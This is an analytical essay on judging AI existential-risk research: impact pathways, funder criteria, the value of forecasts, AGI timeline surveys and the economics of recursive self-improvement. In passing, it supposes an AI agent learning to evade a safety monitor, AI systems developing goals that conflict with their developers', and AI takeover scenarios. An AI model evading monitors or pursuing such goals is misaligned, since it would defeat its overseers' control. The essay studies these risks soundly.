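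### Why a direct link may be too much to ask

Hendrycks and Mazeika included question 3 because they think it is a mistake to require every safety paper to show a direct link to a specific failure. They argue that complex systems often fail from several causes, which may act at once or feed back into each other, rather than from one root cause that sets off a sequence of events, which is what older methods of accident analysis look for. For example, a rival's launch might lead a company to shorten its testing, while its operators have seen so many false alarms that they ignore a real one. No single event explains the resulting accident. A paper that made false alarms rarer would have helped without fixing any particular fault in the AI, but a reviewer who insists on a direct link would reject it.

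Behind this argument is a way of breaking down risk that safety engineers use:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, exposure is how far people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily the danger harms them. A chemical company can reduce the risk from leaks by using less dangerous chemicals, building its plant far from towns, or giving its workers protective clothing. In AI, alignment research reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure by helping operators find problems sooner, and work on robustness reduces vulnerability. Hendrycks and Mazeika's fourth category, systemic safety, covers the institutions around the AI and can affect all three, so its effects are hard to trace to one failure.

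The multiplication signs only mean that the terms interact, so nobody can use this formula to calculate a probability. In an extended version, Hendrycks and Mazeika divide by people's ability to cope afterwards. They note that this ability may be zero once people lose control of a powerful AI, which makes the risk limitless. The formula is mainly useful for noticing ways to reduce the risk that a reviewer might otherwise miss.

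Their list of diffuse factors includes safety culture, the cost of safety features, the size and budget of safety teams, the judgement of leaders, and competition. Some of these depend on timing. They cite an estimate from a report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. A method that is ready early may therefore become part of the design. Other work may go unused until a crisis. By then, methods for detecting unusual behaviour in AI systems could be simple and reliable enough for regulators to require them.

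All this is a good reason to take diffuse causes seriously in general. It doesn't show that a particular paper changes any of them.

### A story for almost any paper

A paper on the acoustics of meeting rooms is plainly irrelevant to existential risk, even though every step in an argument linking the two is possible. Better acoustics mean that ministers mishear each other less often, so they make better decisions in a crisis. That makes war less likely, and without a war, states have less reason to build AI weapons.

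*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) includes a completed X-Risk Sheet that traces a similar path. The paper introduced Autocast, a set of several thousand questions from forecasting platforms that tests how well AI systems predict events. According to the sheet, automated forecasts could help political leaders make better decisions and avoid moments that might spark a large conflict. This would lower the risk of a conflict speeding up the weaponisation of AI. Forecasting is much more closely linked to decisions than acoustics is, but the form does not require authors to demonstrate that link.

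Academics have long written such stories to win grants. British grant applications had included separate statements about future impact since 2006. For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed 50 senior academics at two universities in Britain and Australia about how they wrote such statements, and found that embellishment was normal, Times Higher Education reported. Some interviewees, especially in subjects like theoretical physics and literary theory, called the predictions "charades" or "made up stories", according to The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*. In January 2020 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main research funder, dropped the separate statements, saying in an internal memo that in most cases they did not help it make better funding decisions.

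Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela (2020) responded that statements of future impact can be meaningful and proposed a framework for assessing them. Ma (2020), in *Works of fiction*, examined statements that researchers had sent to Science Foundation Ireland and found that they often encouraged a narrow, short-term view of impact. Ma recommended paying more attention to the pathway to impact and less to immediate outcomes.

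For the completed X-Risk Sheets, Hendrycks and Mazeika chose five papers that they believed reduce the risk, including two they had co-written. They give no example of a paper that comes out badly, so it is still hard to know whether the questions would expose one.

A reviewer can ask who would use the result, which decision they would make differently because of it, and what other result would have ruled out the proposed path to reducing the risk. These questions would make it harder to invent a vague story about how the paper helps.

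Autocast's sheet does poorly on the first two. It lists possible users, including legislatures, regulators, industry associations and company managers, but no specific decision that any of them faces. A better version might name analysts at a foreign ministry who have to advise on whether a rival's troop movements are an exercise or the start of an invasion. The path would break if these analysts could already get better forecasts than the AI's, because they would have no reason to switch. That was the case in 2022. Calibration error, which measures how far stated probabilities are from how often the events happen, was 8% for the human crowd on the forecasting platforms, 40% for the largest model that worked without the crowd's forecasts, and 17% for a model that learned from them. The paper's real users were other machine-learning researchers, who now had a benchmark to improve on, and any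 benefit to a foreign ministry depended on what they built next.

The authors said they would advise safety researchers to stop working on better forecasting if it turned out to bring unavoidable gains in general capabilities. That is more than most papers offer, but the condition concerns a harmful side effect. The authors didn't say what would show that leaders don't use the forecasts.

Diffuse work can pass all three checks. For example, a paper might make a safety feature cheaper. Its users are engineers at an AI company deciding whether to include the feature in the next release, and the path to lower risk would have broken if the saving had been too small to change their decision. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, another of Hendrycks and Mazeika's five examples, can also pass. It proves that in a broad class of mathematical settings, the best strategy tends to involve gaining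 power. Its users are researchers deciding whether to study power-seeking, and a proof of the opposite would have led them to work on something else.

The last check needs some care, because a study can be useful whichever way it comes out. A forecast, for example, might lead a government either to hurry or to wait. This is the idea behind value of information. But different results should then lead to different actions. If the author would give the same argument for the same action whatever the result, the result doesn't support that action.

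The checks are also somewhat unfair to basic research, whose eventual users may not exist yet. A reviewer could reasonably let a theorist name the researcher who would build on the result next, and judge the path less likely to succeed because so many steps remain.

### Multiplying the steps

Once the steps are on paper, a reviewer can give each a probability, on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying them gives the probability that the whole path works. Multiplying that by the size of the effect gives the expected reduction in risk:

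Expected reduction = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × size of the effect

The probabilities in this example are invented. The monitor has a 0.5 probability of still working on systems much more capable than those in the paper. If it does, there is a 0.6 probability that a particular leading company adopts it. If the company adopts it, the monitor has a 0.4 probability of catching a dangerous system that the company's other checks would have missed. If it catches one, there is a 0.5 probability that managers hold the system back despite the commercial pressure to release it.

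0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06

So the path has a 6% chance of working. If success would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the paper lowers it by an expected 0.006 percentage points, or 6 in 100,000.

The size of the effect has to be counterfactual, so it shrinks if another group was about to publish an equally good monitor.

Fairly modest errors in the probabilities give a fivefold range for the chance of success. If every probability is too low by 0.1, the real chance is about 13%, and if every one is too high by 0.1, it is about 2%. The size of the effect is much more uncertain, since two sensible people's estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100 and neither could prove the other wrong. The overall estimate is therefore most useful for comparing papers that aim to prevent the same failure by about the same amount, because the size of the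 effect then cancels out.

Tracing how a result could reduce the risk also helps to locate disagreements. Two reviewers who both call the monitor paper "somewhat relevant" may find that one doubts the method will work on better systems, while the other doubts managers will act on an alarm. More experiments could resolve the first doubt but not the second.

### When multiplying misleads

A paper's result may reduce the risk by more than one path. Suppose a regulator might also require companies to use monitors like this one, and this path has a 5% chance of working. If the two paths were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − (0.94 × 0.95), or nearly 11%. A reviewer who considered only the company would have missed almost half of that chance. However, the paths aren't independent, because both fail if the monitor doesn't work on more capable systems. The probability that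 it does work on them is 0.5, so the total can't exceed 50%, however many users the reviewer thinks of.

Steps within a path can depend on each other too, so the chance of each step should be estimated assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. Suppose half of all AI companies are careful and half are careless. Careful companies have a 0.9 chance of adopting the monitor and a 0.9 chance of heeding its alarm. For careless ones, the chances are 0.3 and 0.1. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5, as in the example. But three-quarters of the companies that adopt the monitor are careful, so the chance that an adopter heeds the alarm is 0.7. Using 0.7 for the last step raises the path's chance of working from 6% to 8.4%. However, the companies that adopt the monitor are also the least likely to have caused a catastrophe without it, so its adoption reduces the risk by less.

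Leaving out steps makes a path look more likely to succeed than it is. The example ignores whether the safety team hears of the paper, whether the monitor raises so few false alarms that people keep it switched on, and whether the agent learns to evade it. If each of these has a 0.7 chance of going well, the estimate falls from 6% to about 2%. The opposite error is to split the path into many small steps and avoid rating any of them as nearly certain for fear of overconfidence. Eight steps at 0.8 each give 17%, even if most of them were never seriously in doubt.

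Critch and Krueger point out that research which makes one AI system serve one person well may lead companies to release many such systems before anyone understands how they will interact. Optimistic authors are especially likely to omit this step. Such a result helps later researchers but could still do harm when companies use it, so an estimate of how much it reduces the risk has to subtract that possible harm.

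A chain of events that either happen or don't is also a poor model of many diffuse effects. Suppose a paper makes safety testing slightly cheaper, and that across 200 releases over ten years the chance that a company skips an important test falls from 10% to 9%. On average, companies skip two fewer tests, though nobody could identify which two or point to a single event that shows the paper's effect. The reviewer can still estimate the benefit by adding up the small changes across releases and judging how much a skipped test matters. This answers Hendrycks and Mazeika's objection to linear stories, but the author still has to name a user of the result and a decision it would affect.

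### What funders asked for in 2025 and 2026

Some funders of AI safety research work out much of the path to impact themselves. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical AI safety research and listed 21 areas it wanted to support. It explained its choice with two scenarios. In the first, companies widely deploy AI agents of nearly human ability, and some of these develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. In the second, AI becomes far more capable than people and today's safety techniques stop working. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy warned that it might ask them to connect their proposal to these scenarios. Someone who proposed work in a listed area could reuse most of the funder's reasoning, but the list didn't include economics or forecasting.

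The same organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, asked for more in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. It ruled out governance work without "likely major relevance" to global catastrophic risks from AI. It accepted that many other projects might improve how society adopts AI, but wanted work that could help characterise or mitigate catastrophic risks. Its first criterion was the "theory of change", another name for a path to impact. Applicants needed a plausible strategy for making a catastrophe less likely or less severe, and the activities they wanted funded had to follow from that strategy.

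For research projects, Coefficient Giving expected that a well-defined proposal would often have a specific audience in mind. It also suggested that applicants could test a project's usefulness by listing the most likely findings and checking that at least one would have a specific implication for strategy or policy. Both suggestions are similar to the checks on the user and the decision. The call covered research into timelines and how fast AI might take off, so the economist who estimates how quickly AI is taking over AI research could have applied. Coefficient Giving would probably have expected her to say which officials or companies needed her estimate.

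The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project with a group of public, private and charitable funders. Its *Our priority research areas* counts a project as in scope if it aims to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when they attempt them, or to design systems that don't attempt them. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* for the first round, in 2025, assessed relevance and usefulness to others separately. To be "relevant", a proposal had to fit the project's objectives and explain how it would advance the research priorities, fill a gap in knowledge or give policymakers and practitioners something they could act on. To be "actionable", it had to have tangible outputs and outline "pathways for impact", including how the findings would reach the people who might apply them.

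UKRI is one of the Alignment Project's backers, five years after it abandoned its own impact statements. The two decisions may be consistent, because UKRI's old requirement covered fields as different as literary theory and theoretical physics, whereas every applicant to the Alignment Project has to trace a path to the same small set of problems, which makes implausible paths easier to spot. Applicants had only 500 words to describe the problem, its importance and their solution, so assessors presumably relied a good deal on their own judgment of what would help.

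The Alignment Project awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. Forecasters and economists now have fewer places to apply for funding. Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications for its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning in February 2026, and later that month announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It still has an open call that names forecasting and the economics of AI among the fields that may matter, but that money is mainly for training, events and other field-building rather than the research itself.

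## Judging forecasts by the decisions they could change

Like any other result, a forecast lowers existential risk only if somebody acts differently because of it. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a result before deciding.

### A funder with two programmes

In this invented example, a funder can pay for only one of two programmes. Programme A trains students who will start doing useful research in about ten years, so it is worth more if AI progress is slow. Programme B writes emergency plans that use today's safety techniques, so it is worth more if progress is fast. The funder gives fast progress a probability of 0.4. The values are in arbitrary units of benefit.

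| | Fast progress (0.4) | Slow progress (0.6) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 2 | 6 | 4.4 |
| Programme B | 8 | 3 | 5.0 |

Without more information, the funder should choose B. A perfectly reliable study would let the funder choose B if progress will be fast and A if it will be slow. The expected value would then be (0.4 × 8) + (0.6 × 6) = 6.8, so no study of this question can be worth more than 1.8 to this funder.

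Real studies are informative but imperfect. For these, the formula is:

Value of a study = Σ [P(result) × value of the best choice given that result] − value of the best choice without the study

The sum covers every result the study might have, and each "value" is an expected value.

Suppose the study is right 75% of the time, whether progress is fast or slow. The probability of a "fast" result is (0.4 × 0.75) + (0.6 × 0.25) = 0.45. That result raises the probability of fast progress to 0.30 / 0.45, or about 0.67, and B is then worth 6.33. The probability of a "slow" result is 0.55, and that result lowers the probability of fast progress to 0.10 / 0.55, or about 0.18. A is then worth 5.27 and B only 3.91, so the funder switches to A.

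(0.45 × 6.33) + (0.55 × 5.27) = 5.75

The study is therefore worth 0.75. All of that value comes from the answer "slow", because the answer "fast" would not change what the funder does.

Suppose the study is right only 55% of the time. The answer "slow" then lowers the probability of fast progress from 0.4 to about 0.35. But A is the better choice only when that probability is below one-third, so the funder chooses B after either answer. The study provides some evidence, but it has no value to this funder. With these payoffs, a study has to be right more than about 57% of the time to have any value.

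A study's value also depends on the funder's starting beliefs. The more accurate study can change the choice of anyone who starts with a probability of fast progress between about 14% and 60%. Someone already 90% sure of fast progress will choose B whatever the study finds, and can reasonably call it useless while a less certain colleague calls it valuable. *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* similarly argues that forecasting is wasteful for people whose estimates already favour direct work, if new evidence is unlikely to move those estimates far enough to change the choice.

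A published forecast can inform many people's decisions. To estimate its value, a reviewer should add up the improvements in those decisions, then subtract the cost of the study and the harm from any delay while people wait for it.

### Dates, probabilities, conditions and warnings

Forecasts of arrival dates mostly affect when people act and how long they can wait for results. A foundation might use one to decide whether to spend its money now or invest it, and a student might use one to decide whether to start a doctorate. The forecast has value if their choice would change at some arrival date and the forecast could plausibly move their estimate across that date.

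The probability of an AI catastrophe is more useful for deciding how much to spend on AI safety in total than for choosing between two alignment projects, where it would hardly help. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities of AI catastrophe and of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. A reader of *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* thought this information would be very valuable to the fund, because a high enough probability of catastrophe might lead it to work almost exclusively on AI.

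These probabilities are also the hardest to trust. In an exercise run by the Forecasting Research Institute, one group of participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and another at 0.12%, and nobody will be able to score those forecasts in time to use the results.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if something else happens, such as the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack if companies adopt a certain safeguard. A regulator can roughly estimate the safeguard's effect by comparing this with the chance of an attack if companies don't adopt it, but the two probabilities can also differ for other reasons. For example, companies might adopt the safeguard only after a frightening near miss, in which case attacks could be more likely when the safeguard is in place even though it works. Forecasters therefore have to estimate what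 the safeguard itself would cause, and they can check their forecasts only against what happens with the safeguard or what happens without it, not both.

Early-warning indicators are near-term events that should change people's minds about a later danger. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its two opposed groups to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and, in expectation, most change their beliefs about the risk. An indicator is valuable when the right action depends on the result and the result comes early enough to act on. A government could prepare an emergency law now and pass it only if the warning comes, which may be less burdensome than acting on a forecast today. But if nobody has decided beforehand how to respond, people may spend the warning time arguing about what the indicator means.

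### What the 2026 forecasts could change

The most detailed recent survey is the eighth round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

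The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the panel's overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, not 50%. Its probability of AGI by 2039 is about 20%. (Both figures are rough, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.) The 2039 figure would be more useful to a foundation considering a schools programme whose benefits would come around 2040. If the programme is worthless once AGI exists, the forecast reduces its expected value by about a fifth, which could change the foundation's choice only if another programme was nearly as good.

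The foundation would also need to know what the panel meant by AGI. In the main text, the institute defines it as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A footnote instead refers to the first commercial system to outperform the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition requires more skill and sets no limit on cost.

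Another problem is that the question asks what most panellists will agree on. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised another of the panel's questions for asking panellists to predict each other's answers. A reader pointed out that questions about other people's views can make respondents more candid, but for a funder they still add a step between the forecast and the event.

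Some of the panel's results are hard to connect to any decision. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among experts who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. It isn't clear who would act differently because of a rise of 0.2 levels.

The panel's forecasts of how long a task AI systems can reliably complete (their "time horizons") have clearer uses. The median expert expected a system to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. A company that needs two years to build safeguards against agents working unsupervised all day would have to start immediately if the superforecasters are right, but might have time to spare if the experts are.

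Both groups may have been too cautious. When the survey opened, the longest task that any system could complete at that rate took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research organisation METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, 18 minutes short of the median forecast for the end of the year.

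Medians also hide how much the experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if funders knew which experts to trust, much of the uncertainty would remain.

The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of the automated coder, a milestone earlier than AGI. It is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and that Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The first reason the update lists is a switch to a newer version of METR's measurements.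 By August, the project reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter, but that it was somewhat more confident in them because its model and evidence had improved.

The 2028 and 2050 forecasts concern different milestones, so the gap between them is not simply a disagreement. An AI company could stop needing human programmers years before AI outperforms most lawyers, doctors and accountants at all their desk work. The automated coder is the more useful milestone for someone worried about AI R&D automation (using AI to do the research that produces better AI), because dangerous capabilities might follow it quickly.

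The spring revision could matter to a safety team planning a tool that will be ready at the end of 2028, since that date falls before Kokotajlo's old median and after his new one. It matters much less to a student starting a four-year doctorate in autumn 2026, who would finish after both. Even the safety team shouldn't treat the median as a deadline, because Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that the automated coder arrives later.

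The project's members had earlier written *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop over a few years. Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific sequence of events can be valuable even if that sequence is unlikely. For example, a government official might learn from a scenario that nobody has authority to inspect an AI company in an emergency, which would be useful to know whether the emergency came in 2027 or 2035.

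### How earlier forecasts fared

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. For that outcome and the results on three benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

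Four outcomes are a small sample, and a single burst of progress in language models could explain all of them. But the panel later made a similar mistake. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. A reader commented that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem but together had solved three different ones. The jump in capability was therefore smaller than the scores suggest.

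Forecasters haven't always underestimated progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also expected too much progress in some climate technologies. A funder who moves every expert date a few years earlier may therefore be correcting for an error that the next forecasts won't repeat.

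Experts' long-range forecasts also shift. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two large surveys of AI researchers, one published in 2018 with a median of 2061 and one from 2023 with a median of 2047. Some of that shift may be a sound response to evidence, but it may also reflect a long-standing habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2026 panel's median of 2050, 24 years away, fits that habit, though the panel used its own definition. Surveying the same people repeatedly should help show which experts respond sensibly to evidence.

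The 2022 tournament provides a useful baseline for judging new forecasts. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend algorithm. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, if a funder could get an equally good forecast by extending a trend line, an expensive survey would do little to change the decision.

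The tournament also casts doubt on using short-term accuracy to decide whose probability of catastrophe to believe. Participants' accuracy so far had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-term risks. More questions resolve in 2030, so the Forecasting Research Institute may find a relationship then.

A forecast with known weaknesses can still improve a decision, but trusting it too much is the bigger danger. If the funder in the example believes the study is right 75% of the time when it is right only 55% of the time, they will switch to programme A whenever the answer is "slow". Their expected benefit then falls to 4.91, from 5.0 without the study.

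Forecasters can also lose their audience when they get a date wrong. In the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a commenter who had worked on *AI 2027* guessed that if one of its June 2027 developments came in 2030 instead, many people would still give its authors some credit, though certainly not everyone.

### The dispute over funding

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* started an argument in 2026 about whether forecasting should receive charitable funding. Its author had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold for about a year. He estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and saw very little evidence that it had improved decisions. For comparison, he cited hens freed from cages and roughly 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity.

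Part of his objection was that forecasters start with a tool and then look for problems to use it on. He accepted that a few speculative grants might have made sense, because the benefits could have been huge, but thought funders should stop once such grants fail. He thought the funding continued for cultural reasons, because effective altruists enjoy forecasting as a game and it lets them feel that they are improving the world's reasoning.

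The spending figure is contested. The Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy he had included, replied that it hadn't received millions and earned most of its income from clients, and he promised a correction. Another commenter thought that forecasting took perhaps $10 million a year of the money available for AI and the long-term future, and only if you count projects such as *AI 2027* and METR. A third said that Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, which has since closed, made $15.9 million in grants in 2025.

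The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive declared an interest and replied in the comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. The chief executive claimed that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their systems' capabilities, advised senior US national security officials, and informed research at American and British government agencies, but gave few details because much of this work is confidential.

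One of its examples is easier to check. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, and that this would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. The institute heard that these findings helped to inspire a Coefficient Giving call for proposals on better benchmarks, and the public call cites the tournament. The reply also mentioned citations in the International AI Safety Report and in newspapers. These citations show that people read the forecasts, but not that the forecasts changed a decision, since a citation can support a decision already made.

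The confidential claims deserve some weight, since companies and security officials rarely publish the advice they receive. But an outsider can't tell whether that advice changed a policy. Advice can also change a policy for the worse. If superforecasters underestimate AI, a company that relies on them might relax a safeguard it needed. A funder could ask in confidence what the company had planned to do, which forecast changed the plan, and how.

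The chief executive thought the institute was most comparable to organisations such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also diffuse, and argued that with billions of dollars going to AI policy, spending a very small share on making beliefs clearer seems reasonable. This would be a strong argument if the clearer beliefs then changed how some of those billions were spent. The chief executive openly acknowledged the institute's weaknesses, including its difficulty in identifying accurate forecasters of AI and in matching conditional forecasts to decision-makers' needs, but still considered conditional forecasts of policies often the most helpful kind, and thought prediction markets had no good way to produce them.

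A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, which has made many forecasting grants, saw little point in paying for more precise calibration, because he knew of no important institution that would respond differently to forecasts of 63% and 65%. He was more hopeful about a grant to establish a forecasting practice at a security think tank. People he interviewed thought the main benefit came from framing good questions and exposing disagreements, and that accurate forecasts were almost a by-product. The value-of-information formula leaves out that benefit because it includes only the value of what people learn from the answer.

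Others think funders have paid for plenty of forecasts but too little work with the people who might use them. According to *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, when its author asked dozens of policy officials about reports from forecasting platforms, most laughed and said they had no time. The British government and American intelligence both closed their internal forecasting markets. Yet the team that trains 50,000 British policy officials wanted workshops, and the author couldn't find funding for them.

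The institute's chief executive also expected AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. How soon this might happen is disputed. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that a blog post by the institute oversimplified superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. Tests that compare people with machines also tend to cover short periods. Metaculus (2026) ran a tournament for 173 bots in which all 297 scored questions resolved between January and May, so the results are little guide to how well bots would predict a catastrophe decades away.

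### Whether people already know enough about timelines

Critics of timelines research often accept that dates matter but doubt that better estimates would change much. Surveys and statements by leading researchers have already established that AGI this century is a serious possibility, and another survey is unlikely to persuade people who still dismiss the idea. Many useful actions are also the same across a wide range of dates. For example, governments need to test dangerous systems and hire people who understand them whether AGI comes in five years or seven.

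Suppose the funder in the example finds a programme C, which is worth 6 whether progress is fast or slow. Without a study, C is now the best choice. With the 75% study, the funder would still choose B after "fast" but would stay with C after "slow". The study raises the expected value from 6 to 6.15, so it is worth only 0.15, a fifth of what it was worth before. People who know of a good programme that works on any timeline have less reason to pay for forecasts.

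Some decisions do depend on dates, however. A political campaigner would want to know whether the crucial choices about AI will come before or after the next US president takes office in January 2029. If a technology takes 30 years to develop and has to be ready before AGI, it loses more than half its value when the median arrival date for AGI is 20 years away. And if a very expensive safety measure would be useful only if powerful AI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of such an early arrival doubles the amount worth spending on the measure. These decisions depend on differences of several years or large changes in probability, so a revision of a few months will rarely affect them.

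In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor question the argument that, even if the date is uncertain, people should concentrate on early arrival because fewer people are prepared for it and the danger is greater. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They define "leverage" as the impact a person can expect to have if a given timeline turns out to be true, regardless of how likely that timeline is.

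For work to prevent AI from taking over, Taylor and MacAskill calculate impact as the reduction in the risk of takeover multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Their biggest disagreement with the usual argument is about the value of that future. Taylor roughly estimates it at 0.21 for the 2027 world and 0.27 for the 2035 world, while MacAskill estimates 0.044 and 0.068. Their main worry about 2027 is that a small group could seize extreme power during a very rapid transition. They expect the value to fall again by 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence over AI.

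Taylor's numbers are roughly four to five times as large as MacAskill's, but their ratios of the 2035 value to the 2027 value are similar, at about 1.3 and 1.5. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could achieve this larger reduction. They doubt that funders could, because new projects can't spend large sums quickly and money has longer to grow if AI arrives later. For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, they tentatively favour focusing on timelines of ten years or more, because they think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover and benefit from the improvement in those cases.

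They call the piece a rough research note, and admit they could easily have got the opposite result if they had made the estimates on a different day. They care more about the method, which makes people consider how good the future would be if a takeover were prevented.

Their argument also gives forecasters a more precise target. Suppose a funder accepts the ratios, could reduce the risk of takeover equally in either world, and is choosing only between planning for 2027 and planning for 2035. The funder should choose 2027 only if it is at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as likely as 2035, so a forecast that moved the odds across that threshold would be valuable. An experienced researcher with much better opportunities in the 2027 world might keep planning for 2027 unless the forecast made it very unlikely.

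The choice between preparing for short and long timelines may also be less stark. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* expected work aimed at short timelines to remain quite useful if AI took longer, and work aimed at long timelines to transfer less well if AI came sooner. If so, preparing for an early arrival wastes less effort when the forecast is wrong, and funders have less to gain from knowing the date.

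## Judging economic studies of AI

Economists who study AI mostly measure ordinary things, such as how much research a company gets for its money or how many young accountants find jobs. Their results can be relevant to existential risk if they help people judge whether AI progress is about to speed up, whether human influence will shrink as human work becomes less necessary, how much safety is worth, or how strongly competition pushes developers to neglect it. But even an excellent study of AI and jobs may provide very little evidence on any of these questions.

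### Whether AI research speeds itself up

Once an automated coder exists, better AI could do better AI research, which would produce still better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might increase the risk of humans losing control.

Some feedback of this kind is normal, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. The important question is how strong the feedback is. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) built a series of economic models to work out how strong it would have to be for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

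Their models track algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a system of a given ability. Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. Researchers now start from a better base, which may help them, or may mean that they have already found the easy improvements. The better algorithms also make AI more capable, and the AI then helps with the research. Progress accelerates by itself if these effects add up to more than 1:

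(effect of algorithms on discovery) + (effect of AI capabilities on discovery × effect of algorithms on capabilities) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. If the sum is 0.9, algorithms that are 1% better raise the amount discovered each year by only 0.9%, so the percentage growth rate gradually falls. If the sum is 1, the growth rate is steady. If it is above 1, growth keeps getting faster even with no extra researchers or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. Fully automating AI research isn't enough to cause this, because the difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than the AI's ability to find them.

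The loop could also speed up progress strongly at first and then weaken, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI researchers might run short of data or of computing power for experiments, or still need people for research that requires judgement. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would still use half as much as before, so overall efficiency could only double. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI might improve quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code, but more slowly at most other work.

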